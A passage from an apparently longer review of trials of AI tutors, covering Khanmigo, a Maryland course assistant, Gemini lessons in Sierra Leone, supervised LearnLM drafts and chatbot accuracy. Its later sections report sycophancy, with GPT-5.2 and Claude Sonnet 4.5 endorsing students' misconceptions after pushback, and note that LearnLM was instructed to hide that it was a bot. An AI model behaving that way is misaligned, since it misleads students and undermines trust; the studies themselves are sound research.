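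The researchers in effect divided the average second-year gain, 0.08 SD, by the share of that year that students in the chosen grades spent in the remedial program, about 60 percent, to get 0.14 SD. This assumes that students keep no benefit after they leave the program. If they keep some, which seems likely, 0.14 SD is too high.

Khan's point about the comparison group is stronger. In 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades used rival products such as IXL, Zearn or Waggle, so the trial measures what Khan Academy adds to programs schools already have. A district deciding whether to switch needs that result more than a comparison with students who used no software.

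Khan Academy doesn't dispute that students rarely used Khanmigo. According to Oreopoulos and Low, its leaders had already told the news site Chalkbeat in April 2026 that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to come up with questions to ask it. The organization has since rebuilt its classroom product so that Khanmigo starts helping during practice without waiting for the student to open it. Khan Academy says all its partner districts will use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

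The redesign came too late for the trial, but a smaller change took effect during it. From January 29, 2026, the chat window opened by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded. The logs show no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo. An open window is easier to ignore than a tutor that responds to each mistake. The Socratic tutor that Asher and colleagues tested responded to each mistake and raised scores, but the participants were paid adults, not 12-year-olds in a remedial class.

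### A course chatbot at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built its own chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked university researchers to test it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the trial, which ran in the fall of 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. Rice is one of the paper's ten authors.

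The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant to their course pages. The other 15 taught as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials the instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guides students toward an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term, so most students with access had something closer to an ordinary chatbot.

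Final grades in classes with the assistant were 0.29 SD lower across all courses, and 0.37 SD lower in the more reliable comparison between sections of the same course. Students in sections with the assistant also visited the course site on fewer days, and their recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Unlike the students in Turkey and China, they did no better on homework. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents had not completed college, as for others.

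Yet Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those used it for only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and engineering courses, around exam dates. Bartanen argues that a tool hardly anyone used should have had no measurable effect, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

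The average loss of 0.37 SD is implausibly large for a direct effect of using the assistant. Only 15 of every 100 students with access opened it, so if it harmed only them, they would have lost about 2.5 SD each (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. If a single session did no harm, the loss would fall on only 9 students in every 100, at about 4 SD each. Even with the lower estimate of 0.29 SD, each user would have lost about 1.9 SD. By comparison, Strömberg and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.4 SD in the Chinese county after months of regular chatbot use, on a measure that exaggerates the loss.

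Students who never opened the assistant must therefore have got lower grades too. Liu and colleagues think that its presence may have changed how whole classes worked, and that the result depends on how common AI already was at the university and outside it. According to this explanation, as summarized in L O L G O P's blog post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026), an official assistant on the course page made AI seem expected or permitted. Students who took it as a sign that AI was acceptable might have kept using ChatGPT, which the university's logs would not show.

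That is possible, but a 0.37 SD drop in the average is large for such an indirect cause. The signal would have to have affected every student that much, or half of them twice as much. Liu and colleagues also found that students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say they had asked the instructor fewer questions. But those students had chosen to use it, and they were too few to explain lower participation across a whole class.

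Differences between the instructors could also have produced the gap. Instructors set the quizzes and award the grades, so one who grades strictly or assigns little online work lowers the figures for a whole section, whether or not anyone uses a chatbot. Random assignment evens out such differences when there are many instructors, but with 15 on each side, a few unusual ones can strongly affect the result. The result for all courses is already uncertain because a gap that large could occur by chance nearly 10 times in 100.

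About 74 percent of the few users' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7 percent were for comments on the student's own work. Bartanen therefore objects to the title of a version released in October 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, because asking a chatbot a single question is hardly tutoring. The trial provides little evidence about tutors that guide students step by step.

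Rice told Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university has no clear findings from the study and needs to learn what would make such a tool work. The university has not extended the assistant to the whole campus. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports a similar trial, in which students in an introductory marketing course who had a tutor based on the course materials did no better or worse than students without one. Those who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

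### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers decided when students would use the chatbot and what for. Google ran the trial with the organization Fab AI in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, and the other half had ordinary lessons. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

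Google asked teachers to use Guided Learning in two of the four mathematics lessons each week for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class discussed what they had learned before the teacher summed up. Teachers prepared the opening prompts themselves. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so extra training alone can't explain a difference between the classes.

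On a test by an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher, counting students who missed sessions. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the trial randomized only 48 classes. Google says the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but the conversion assumes students in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. The same gain would be well under a year's progress in reading for American pupils in the upper elementary grades.

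Use was far higher than in Tennessee or Maryland. Students in the Guided Learning classes averaged about 15 hours, more than Google had asked for, and 69 percent reached 12 hours. Nearly all the messages were about the lesson, and only 5 percent of conversations were mainly attempts to get a direct answer. Students had less reason to want one because they worked in pairs with a teacher present and were about to discuss the same material with that teacher.

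Students with higher starting scores gained more. Each additional SD in starting score was associated with a 0.195 SD larger gain. A student one SD above the average would have gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below it about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that weaker students lacked motivation, reading skills or experience with computers. Guided Learning is mostly text, so slow readers have to get through the explanation before they can start on the mathematics.

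The trial evaluated Google's own product, though Google registered its plan in advance and had someone else do the testing. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Besides Gemini, the Guided Learning classes had devices, work in pairs and a fixed lesson structure, any of which might help in schools where qualified teachers are scarce. Google describes the program as a combination and considers the teachers' part as essential as Gemini's.

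World Bank researchers tested a similar combination in Nigeria in 2024, using Microsoft Copilot, which then ran GPT-4. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students practised English in pairs at after-school computer sessions, with teachers guiding them. The researchers randomly chose participants from the students who had signed up, and the rest got no extra sessions. Participants scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English and 0.31 higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain on the whole test partly reflects practice with computers.

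The Nigerian students also had more teaching than the comparison group, and extra hours of English with a teacher would probably have raised scores even without a chatbot. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones. In both countries, students with better results at the start gained most, and girls gained more than boys.

Oreopoulos and Low cite a third African example, Rori, a mathematics tutor that students reach through WhatsApp. In 11 Ghanaian schools that held two sessions a week, students gained about 0.36 SD more than students without it. All three programs set aside time for the chatbot, as did the one in Tennessee, where students did the exercises but rarely talked to the tutor. In the Gemini and Copilot sessions, the lesson consisted of working with the chatbot, so students could not complete it without opening the chatbot.

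### The five-percent problem

Many students barely used education software long before chatbots. Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem" in 2024. Companies often report large gains for students who use a program as recommended, but as a rule of thumb only about 5 percent of students do. Oreopoulos and Low note that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year.

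If that 5 percent gain 0.30 SD and the other students in a district gain nothing, the company can truthfully report a gain of 0.30 SD for its regular users. But the district's average would rise by only 0.015 SD, which is too small for any test to detect. The tutor may not have caused the 0.30 SD gain either, because such keen students might have improved anyway.

Students may not use an AI tutor even when they have time set aside for it. *Access is Not Enough* reports two randomized trials in which elementary school pupils had sessions for using an AI reading tutor. Nearly half the pupils working on their own never used it. The others averaged two to five minutes a week, although their schools expected two half-hour sessions. In both trials, pupils who had an adult assigned to keep them working used the tutor more.

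A study in Arizona found an apparent gain from Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can talk, follow work on a virtual whiteboard and appear as a cartoon of the student's own teacher. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley had access to it in the 2025–26 school year, and teachers chose which problems to assign. Barshay reports that half the students solved at least two problems a week, and that these students scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this with about three months of learning.

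The study can't show that Goblins caused the gain, because students weren't randomly assigned to use it. Those who finished two problems a week may have been more motivated than classmates with the same earlier scores. Their teachers also differed in whether they assigned Goblins to the whole class, only to struggling students, or not at all, and a teacher who regularly sets and checks extra practice may get better results with any program. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial.

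Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6 percent of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a common recommendation for such software. That is close to the usual 5 percent. Jing Liu, who led both the Goblins and the Maryland studies, suspects that students liked talking aloud to a familiar face. The tutor could also speak Spanish and six other languages, and it reached some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage.

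### Who uses the tutor, and how

Students differ in both how and how much they use an AI tutor. In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of one commercial tutor in 200 classes at ten universities and colleges in the spring of 2025. The tutor searched each instructor's materials and offered about 30 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The data cover 11,406 students, counting anyone in more than one class once for each class.

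The typical student had only five conversations with the tutor in a term. The researchers sorted conversations into four types by what students did in them. In the type they call shallow, about one in ten conversations, students mostly copied and pasted. Students who used the tutor this way tended to keep doing so, while those who engaged deeply moved more freely between types. Deep engagement was more common at highly selective universities.

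The researchers chose the ten institutions with the highest rates of use and the 20 classes with the highest rates in each, so use elsewhere is probably lower. They had no grades or information about individual students' backgrounds. The study therefore shows that students at selective universities use the tutor differently, but not that they learn more because of it. They may use it differently only because their coursework is harder to paste into a chatbot.

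The number of students who try an AI tutor can overstate how much they use it. Of 660 students in a chemistry course that Chen and colleagues cite, 93 percent wrote to the AI tutor at least once, but those who did averaged 4.6 messages over the semester. Stronger students used it selectively, while weaker ones often asked for help before trying a problem.

Struggling students are sometimes more likely to use a tutor. At Maryland, students with the weakest high school grades were generally more likely to open the assistant than stronger students, and Hispanic students were more likely to do so than white students. In the marketing course, students without jobs used the tutor more, as did those who attended in person. Students who work in the evenings may have the least time to work through a chain of hints, even if the tutor is available at midnight.

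An AI tutor can raise average learning and still widen gaps if stronger students learn more from each hour with it. That happened in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, where nearly every student present was using the chatbot. The study of Khan Academy without AI also found that weaker students gained less per hour of practice. Schools that get students to use the tutor more may therefore need to give their weakest students extra support, such as help with reading or the basic skills the lesson assumes.

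### Price and reach

The main argument for AI tutors is that they are cheap enough to give to every student. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year in Tennessee, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, it costs 200 times as much as the software for five times the gain, so the software raises scores about 40 times as much per dollar.

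Oreopoulos and Low stress that human tutoring produces more learning per student and that their results are no argument for replacing tutors or teachers. A student who is two years behind needs a large gain, and buying more $15 licences can't provide it, because each student can use only one licence. Even in the large human tutoring programs that Kraft and colleagues reviewed, those with 1,000 students or more, students gained 0.16 SD, about two to three times as much as in the Tennessee program.

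The $15 covers only the licence. The schools already had staff, a room and time in the day for remedial mathematics, and the researchers helped them put the program into practice. A school without those sessions would have to pay for them or have students practise on their own time, which usually means they use the program less. The programs in Sierra Leone and Nigeria needed teachers who had learned to plan lessons with a chatbot and one device for every two students. The Nigerian program also needed paid hours after school, but the World Bank team still ranked it among the more cost-effective ways to raise learning in poorer countries.

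An AI tutor also takes up students' time, which the licence fee doesn't include. The Tennessee students practised on Khan Academy in place of other remedial work, and attended just as often as the comparison grades. A school that replaces time with a good teacher with a cheap program may lose more than it saves, but a school whose remedial sessions are mostly worksheets has less to lose. For that school, even a gain of 0.06 SD for $15 is reasonable, although the evidence so far links the gain to the exercises and not the chatbot.

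## What do human teachers and tutors add?

Human teachers and tutors mainly add a sense of when to push a student and when to stop, and they can get students to do more work. It is less clear whether they improve an AI tutor by checking its messages, because the main trial of a supervised AI tutor did not include a group that used the same tutor without supervision.

Schools and companies have tried three ways of keeping a person involved in AI tutoring. A person can approve each message the AI drafts, the AI can advise a human tutor who runs the session, or a person can keep students working while the AI teaches. None of these saves much staff time. Approving messages saved about 15 seconds a chat in a simulation, and advising a tutor saves no time because the tutor still does the teaching. In two reading trials, pupils with a tutor to encourage them spent only one to four minutes a week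 longer on the software.

### Approving the AI's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial in which human tutors approved an AI tutor's messages to students. Google ran it with Eedi, a British company whose mathematics platform schools use in lessons. The trial took place in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question of a topic wrong, the software offered help. Every question was multiple-choice, and each wrong option matched a known misconception, so the student's choice showed the probable reason for the mistake.

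The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a short prewritten hint and 74 to get a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. This version of LearnLM was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, wrote the human messages and reviewed LearnLM's drafts, which they could send, edit or replace.

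Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 percent including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44 percent needed a different pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor imitated the usual reaction: "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" LearnLM had instructions to end the session once the student had resolved the misconception, but it was also allowed to probe further in case the student was guessing.

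Another 34 percent of the edits made a message clearer or better suited to the question, and about 20 percent changed its tone. Tutors who reviewed the edits found no harmful content and only five factual errors. In one, LearnLM told a student that they had called an event certain when they had called it impossible. Another was a message containing stray Chinese characters.

The table shows how students did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

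| Help after a mistake | Same question right on the second try | First question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| None needed | n/a | 69.0% |

The last column is a better measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's students did 5.5 percentage points better than the human tutors' students, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. Google and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent. But students started the next topic on the same day, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a week later.

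LearnLM's lead over the hints was larger, at 10.1 points, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 15.4. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis compares two groups of students but seems to treat each student's many answers as independent. The researchers also counted a chat as a hint if the student cancelled it before the first message, and students who cancel may be less interested in learning.

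The human tutors may have done slightly worse because they were too quick to help. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, the company's behavioural scientist, Bibi Groot, suggests that the tutors fixed misconceptions as fast as possible, while LearnLM made students explain their thinking. If so, some of the tutors' edits for pace may have removed questions that would have helped. The trial can't settle this, because no student chatted with LearnLM unsupervised.

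The chat window also looked the same whether a person or LearnLM was writing. The researchers had told students that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM had instructions to hide that it was a bot. Students may try harder for a person than for a program, so an AI tutor that is open about being an AI might not do as well.

After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation to estimate staff time. Six tutors answered chats while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute until the tutor couldn't keep up. Tutors working alone managed 2.3 chats at once, and those approving LearnLM's drafts managed 3.5. But the supervised chats lasted longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the number a tutor could complete in an hour rose only from 35 to 41. The cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86, of which less than half a penny was for LearnLM and the rest was the tutor's pay. The estimate assumes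 a steady stream of students, but in the trial, tutors had to be on call throughout the lessons, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

### The second Eedi trial

A larger trial began in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students at ten UK secondary schools, in the year groups from about 12 to 15, over 12 weeks. When students answer a question wrongly, they get one of four kinds of help:

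- prewritten exercises and videos
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with added information about the student, such as past mistakes
- a human tutor without AI

*Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) keeps each student in one group throughout, so it can measure effects that build up over a term. The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardized test from another company. The researchers had planned to enroll 1,200 students, mainly to compare the two AI groups. With that number, the trial would have only about a 59 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 SD gain from information about the student.

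Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not seem to have published them by early December. A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because 12 weeks may be too short for one to appear. In an earlier trial of Eedi's platform with 3,448 pupils, there was no clear gain after six months but a gain of 0.17 SD after a year. The new trial also won't show what tutors' approval contributes, because a tutor checks every message in both AI groups.

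### Unsupervised AI against a teacher

Researchers at the University of Cambridge compared an AI tutor with teachers, according to Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Students aged 16 to 18 at one institution in England worked on hard mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds, using either Khan Academy's AI tutor, a one-to-one teacher, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints and held back answers.

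Students with a teacher solved the most problems. In the second round, those with the AI tutor reported more effort than those with a teacher, perhaps because the AI kept them going or because the teachers made the problems easier. Afterwards, 19.2 percent of the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8 percent of the teacher group and 32 percent of the search group. The three groups were about equally willing to take on hard problems later. The trial covered only one institution and did not test how well students could solve problems without help afterwards.

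Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, also from December 2026, similarly reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The adults preparing for the GRE did as well with AI tutors as with human ones, but they were probably more motivated than most schoolchildren and may have needed a teacher less.

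### Advising a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that offers suggestions to a human tutor, who runs the session. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a randomized trial of the tool from March to May 2024. The trial included 783 tutors from FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company, and the researchers gave 388 of them access to the tool. The tutors taught mathematics by chat and shared whiteboard to 1,013 pupils at nine schools in a large Southern district. Most of the pupils came from low-income families.

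When a tutor clicked for help, the tool read the latest ten messages and suggested replies, three at a time according to SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones, or choose a different strategy, such as giving an example or asking a simpler question.

Pupils had to pass a short test, called an exit ticket, at the end of each lesson before moving on. With the tool, 66 percent passed, compared with 62 percent without it, a small gain of roughly 0.08 SD. Among pupils whose tutors had low ratings from the company, the pass rate was 65 percent with the tool and 56 percent without. Among pupils of less experienced tutors, it was 68 percent with the tool and 61 percent without. Pupils of these weaker tutors did about as well with the tool as pupils of stronger tutors did without it.

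The tool seems to have worked by changing what tutors did. Tutors who had it were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. Some tutors complained that they had to simplify suggestions that were too advanced for the pupils' grade.

The exit tickets came right after the lesson and covered only what it had taught. The trial was not designed to measure effects on the state's end-of-year tests. It is also unclear whether weaker tutors learned to teach better or taught better only while the suggestions were on the screen, a question researchers also ask about students.

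Tutor CoPilot cost about $20 per tutor per year in AI model fees, less than the average price of an hour with a British online tutor. But a district also has to pay the tutors, so the tool makes sense mainly for a district that already has a tutoring program and wants better results from it. FEV Tutor added the tool to all its sessions after the trial but had stopped operating by January 2025.

### Keeping students working

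Students rarely open an AI tutor on their own, and a person can help by getting them to use it. *Access is Not Enough* tested this in two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. In the first, 174 pupils used it in after-school programs, with program staff as human tutors. In the second, 181 pupils used it during the school day, with middle-school students who did well in English as tutors. The human tutors met groups of two to five pupils, asked how things were going, solved technical problems and encouraged them to read, but did not teach reading.

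Pupils with a tutor used the software more than the comparison group, even though their half-hour sessions set aside only 15 minutes for it and the comparison group had the full half hour. Use rose by one minute a week in the after-school trial, from an average of about two, and by 4.4 minutes in the school-day trial, from about five. Pupils with tutors also read 71 to 80 percent more stories, though in the after-school trial this was only one extra story every five weeks. The company behind the software says pupils need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit.

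Reading scores did not improve. Students with a tutor scored 0.05 SD lower in the first trial and 0.13 SD lower in the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. This is unsurprising, since students with a tutor read only about 22 minutes more over the whole first trial and 98 minutes more over the second.

The tutoring looks like a poor use of staff time. Two half-hour sessions a week for a group of two to five pupils take 12 to 30 minutes of a tutor's time per pupil and add one to four minutes of practice. However, most pupils used the software in only a few of the 14 to 31 weeks, so many sessions probably didn't go as planned. The trials are therefore better evidence about weak programs than about what a tutor can do when pupils attend regularly.

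More intensive support has done better, though with adaptive practice software and not chatbots. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 students in grades 5 to 8 who practised mathematics on IXL. In the spring, university students joined the twice-weekly sessions by video as tutors. For the weaker half of the students, each tutor had about four students and checked on them without waiting for a request. For the stronger half, one tutor answered requests from about ten students. In a session with half an hour of practice, that gives each weaker student about seven and a half minutes of tutor time and each stronger student at most three.

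Students near the middle of the class spent 25 percent more time on task in the spring, when they had human tutors as well as the software, than in the fall, when they had the software alone. Their growth on a standardized test was 61 percent higher. Other things may have changed between fall and spring, so the tutors may not have caused all of the improvement.

Gurung and colleagues also cite a year-long randomized trial in which each tutor had four students at a time, teaching two while the other two used software and swapping the pairs every day. Students gained 0.23 SD on state tests, almost as much as the 0.26 SD in a comparable program with a human tutor every day, and the program cost about 30 percent less. These tutors taught as well as encouraged, which may be why the gain was so much larger than in the reading trials.

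A teacher can also shape how students use a chatbot before the students open it. The teachers in Sierra Leone did this by planning lessons around Gemini, but most instructors at Maryland left the assistant's tutor mode off.

### Can one person really check many chats?

Having a supervisor approve each draft protects students only if the supervisor reads closely enough to notice a bad one. The tutors in the first Eedi trial clearly read the drafts, since they changed a quarter of them, sometimes just to remove an emoji. But they were experienced teachers who knew they were in a seven-week study, and supervisors in everyday use may read less closely.

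The simulation suggests that the job would be harder at full load. A chat has about eight drafts, so 41 chats an hour means roughly 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds, across three or four conversations at a time. Five errors in 3,617 drafts is about one in 720, so a supervisor working at that speed would see an error about every two hours. People who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it carefully, which psychologists call automation bias, and a long run of good drafts would encourage this. As models improve, supervisors will get less practice at catching mistakes.

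A high approval rate therefore can't show whether anyone is checking, because a careful supervisor of an excellent AI tutor would approve about as many messages as one who clicks "approve" without reading. One human tutor in the trial had become disappointed whenever a chat came without AI suggestions. That may just mean that the suggestions were good, but it could also be an early sign that the tutor would stop reading them closely.

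The error count also depends on how carefully the tutors checked the drafts. As Google and Eedi describe it, the review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any wrong message that a tutor approved. But even if the tutors caught only a quarter of the errors, the total would be 20, or under 0.6 percent of the drafts, so the conclusion that factual errors were rare is fairly safe.

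The absence of harmful messages is weaker evidence, because even very rare harm can be serious. The tutors found none in 3,617 drafts, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, even if they missed nothing. At that rate, a company sending a million messages a week would send more than 800 harmful ones.

Researchers could measure supervision by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the supervisor catches, while varying the number of chats and the time spent supervising. Google and Eedi did not report doing this. The supervisor's skill would also matter. Tutor CoPilot helped weaker tutors most, and they are presumably also the least able to spot a bad suggestion. If a school saves money by hiring inexperienced people to approve messages, they may catch few errors.

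Eedi plans to move away from approving every message. Groot describes a system in which the AI tutor runs alone and software alerts a person when a conversation goes off track. This would save far more staff time and might use a supervisor's attention better than hundreds of routine approvals. But in the first trial, tutors changed the pace of the conversation roughly once per chat, often because a student was bored or ready to move on. An alert system may not detect that, and the supervisor would not see the chats it missed unless someone also read a random sample of unflagged chats.

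## How accurate are the explanations, and how well do they teach?

Chatbots get most school-level facts right, but they often miss what a student has done wrong, and they tend to help too much. Errors matter most when students work unsupervised, because they rarely catch the chatbot's mistakes themselves. In one experiment, learners reported only about 15 percent of the errors that researchers had planted. Teaching quality is harder to measure than accuracy, and there is little evidence that students learn more from the chatbots rated best at teaching.

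### What a good explanation needs

Suppose a student starts with 3x + 5 = 20, turns it into 8x = 20 and gets x = 2.5. A chatbot might reply that subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, so x = 5. This is correct, but it doesn't mention the student's mistake, which was adding 3x and 5 as if they were like terms. Given 4x + 2 = 18, the student may well write 6x = 18. The reply also solves the whole problem, so the student only has to copy it.

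Another reply could explain that 3x and 5 can't be combined and then solve the equation. That would address the mistake but leave the student nothing to work out. A better reply would ask the student to put x = 2 into both 3x + 5 and 8x and compare the results. The student would get 11 and 16, see that the expressions differ, and still have the equation to solve.

### How often chatbots are wrong

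*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations that college students and other adults had with 35 chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. College educators configured the chatbots, most of which ran on Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 10 percent of the conversations contained incorrect content. The rate per reply must be lower, since a typical conversation had three or four replies.

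Other faults were more common. In 54 percent of conversations the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher had asked for, and in 37 percent it gave too much information or asked several questions at once. It gave the answer too early in 9 percent.

LearnLM's error rate in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* was far lower, at 0.1 percent of drafts. But its task was easier, because it discussed only multiple-choice mathematics questions, while the EduWild chatbots covered subjects from writing to health sciences.

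If 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are wrong, a student who reads 200 of them has about an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.99^200). At LearnLM's error rate, the chance is 18 percent. These figures assume that errors fall at random, but errors probably cluster in harder topics, so some students will see none and others several.

Some feedback errors do little harm. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on statistics exams, gives the example of a student who enters €0.30 where the answer key has 30 cents. If the feedback marks that wrong, most students will quickly see they were right. A fluent but wrong explanation of a statistical concept does more harm, because the student has no reason to doubt it.

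Better instructions to a chatbot can reduce its errors. Liu and colleagues paid 200 American college students to play the role of a chatbot's intended user. Half used the original chatbots, and the other half used versions with added instructions, including one to check claims and reasoning. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3 percent of conversations with the original versions and 2.1 percent with the new ones. The new versions gave answers away too early more often, in 9.8 percent of conversations compared with 6.0 percent, but with 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

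Researchers at the University of Wollongong took cases in which SmartTest, a law-course chatbot running on GPT-4, had given students poor feedback, and reran them with newer models such as GPT-4.5. The newer models were not consistently better, and some of their replies were less accurate. All of those models are now old, but the result is a reason to retest a tutor whenever its maker changes the model.

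### Why finding a mistake is harder than solving the problem

A model can solve 3x + 5 = 20 just by reaching x = 5, and its training data contain many worked examples of similar problems. To help a student who answers 2.5, it also has to infer how the student got that answer. The error could come from a misconception, an arithmetic slip or a misread question, and the student may not have written down the step that went wrong. Adak and colleagues note that, at least on one benchmark of mathematics tutoring, models that are good at solving problems are not necessarily good at teaching.

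Early chatbots often gave inaccurate explanations. In a 2023 study of 30 faulty student programs, cited in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 found at least one real error in 28 of the programs, but half of its explanations contained an incorrect statement and only a third were completely correct.

Recent models can still miss mistakes, especially when they have to watch a student work. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) reports on children who shared their screens with Google's Gemini while building programs in Scratch, a coding language made of coloured blocks. The researchers analysed 1,170 of Gemini's classroom replies, 555 of which came when the child's work contained a mistake. Gemini clearly identified the mistake in 27 percent of those 555 replies, hinted at it in 6 percent and missed it in 67 percent. It also reported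 48 mistakes that did not exist.

That may exaggerate the problem, because a single mistake that Gemini kept missing could count several times. In a smaller pilot, Gemini missed the mistake in only 8 of 45 such replies. But missing a mistake can do more harm than saying nothing, as when Gemini told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

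A chatbot can correct a student's mistake and then back down when the student objects. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Researchers call the result sycophancy.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hundreds of common misconceptions in six subjects. In each test, a student stated the misconception, the model replied, and the student then pushed back in one of three ways. In about 14 percent of cases, the model's second reply endorsed the misconception or made the correction less clear. The table shows how often each model did this.

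| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Said that their notes or teacher agreed with them | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The wording of the first message also affected how often Claude gave way. Claude did so 27 percent of the time when the student sounded unsure at first and then used advanced terms, and 12 to 14 percent of the time when the student sounded more confident at first. GPT-5.2 gave way about equally often however confident the student sounded.

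Across both models, sycophancy was most common in chemistry (17.5 percent) and economics (16.9 percent) and least common in biology (10.4 percent). GPT-5.2 was sycophantic in 29 percent of the economics cases in which the student asked not to be told they were wrong, but in under 2 percent of the computer science cases in which the student used advanced terms.

The models may have given way in more than 14 percent of cases. Two LLMs scored the replies. The researchers checked 98 usable cases in which the two had agreed and overturned 10 that both had passed. If that sample is typical, the models gave way in a little over 20 percent of cases. But an LLM invented the misconceptions and the students' messages came from templates, so real students may push less hard or less often. The study also did not test whether anyone came to believe the misconception.

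Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher, for example on notation, and that blunt correction can discourage students. They count a reply as a failure only if it confirms or obscures something false.

Smaller models seem more easily misled by a student's wrong suggestion. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) cites a simulated test in which such suggestions made models less accurate, and small models' accuracy dropped the most. This matters for schools because developers often use small models to keep a product cheap.

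There is much less evidence on how quality varies by language. Adak and colleagues warn that findings about LLM tutors come mostly from mathematics and programming and may not hold in multilingual settings. The Scratch lessons were not in English, which may have contributed to Gemini's misses, but the size of any effect is unclear from the figures.

### Do students notice the errors?

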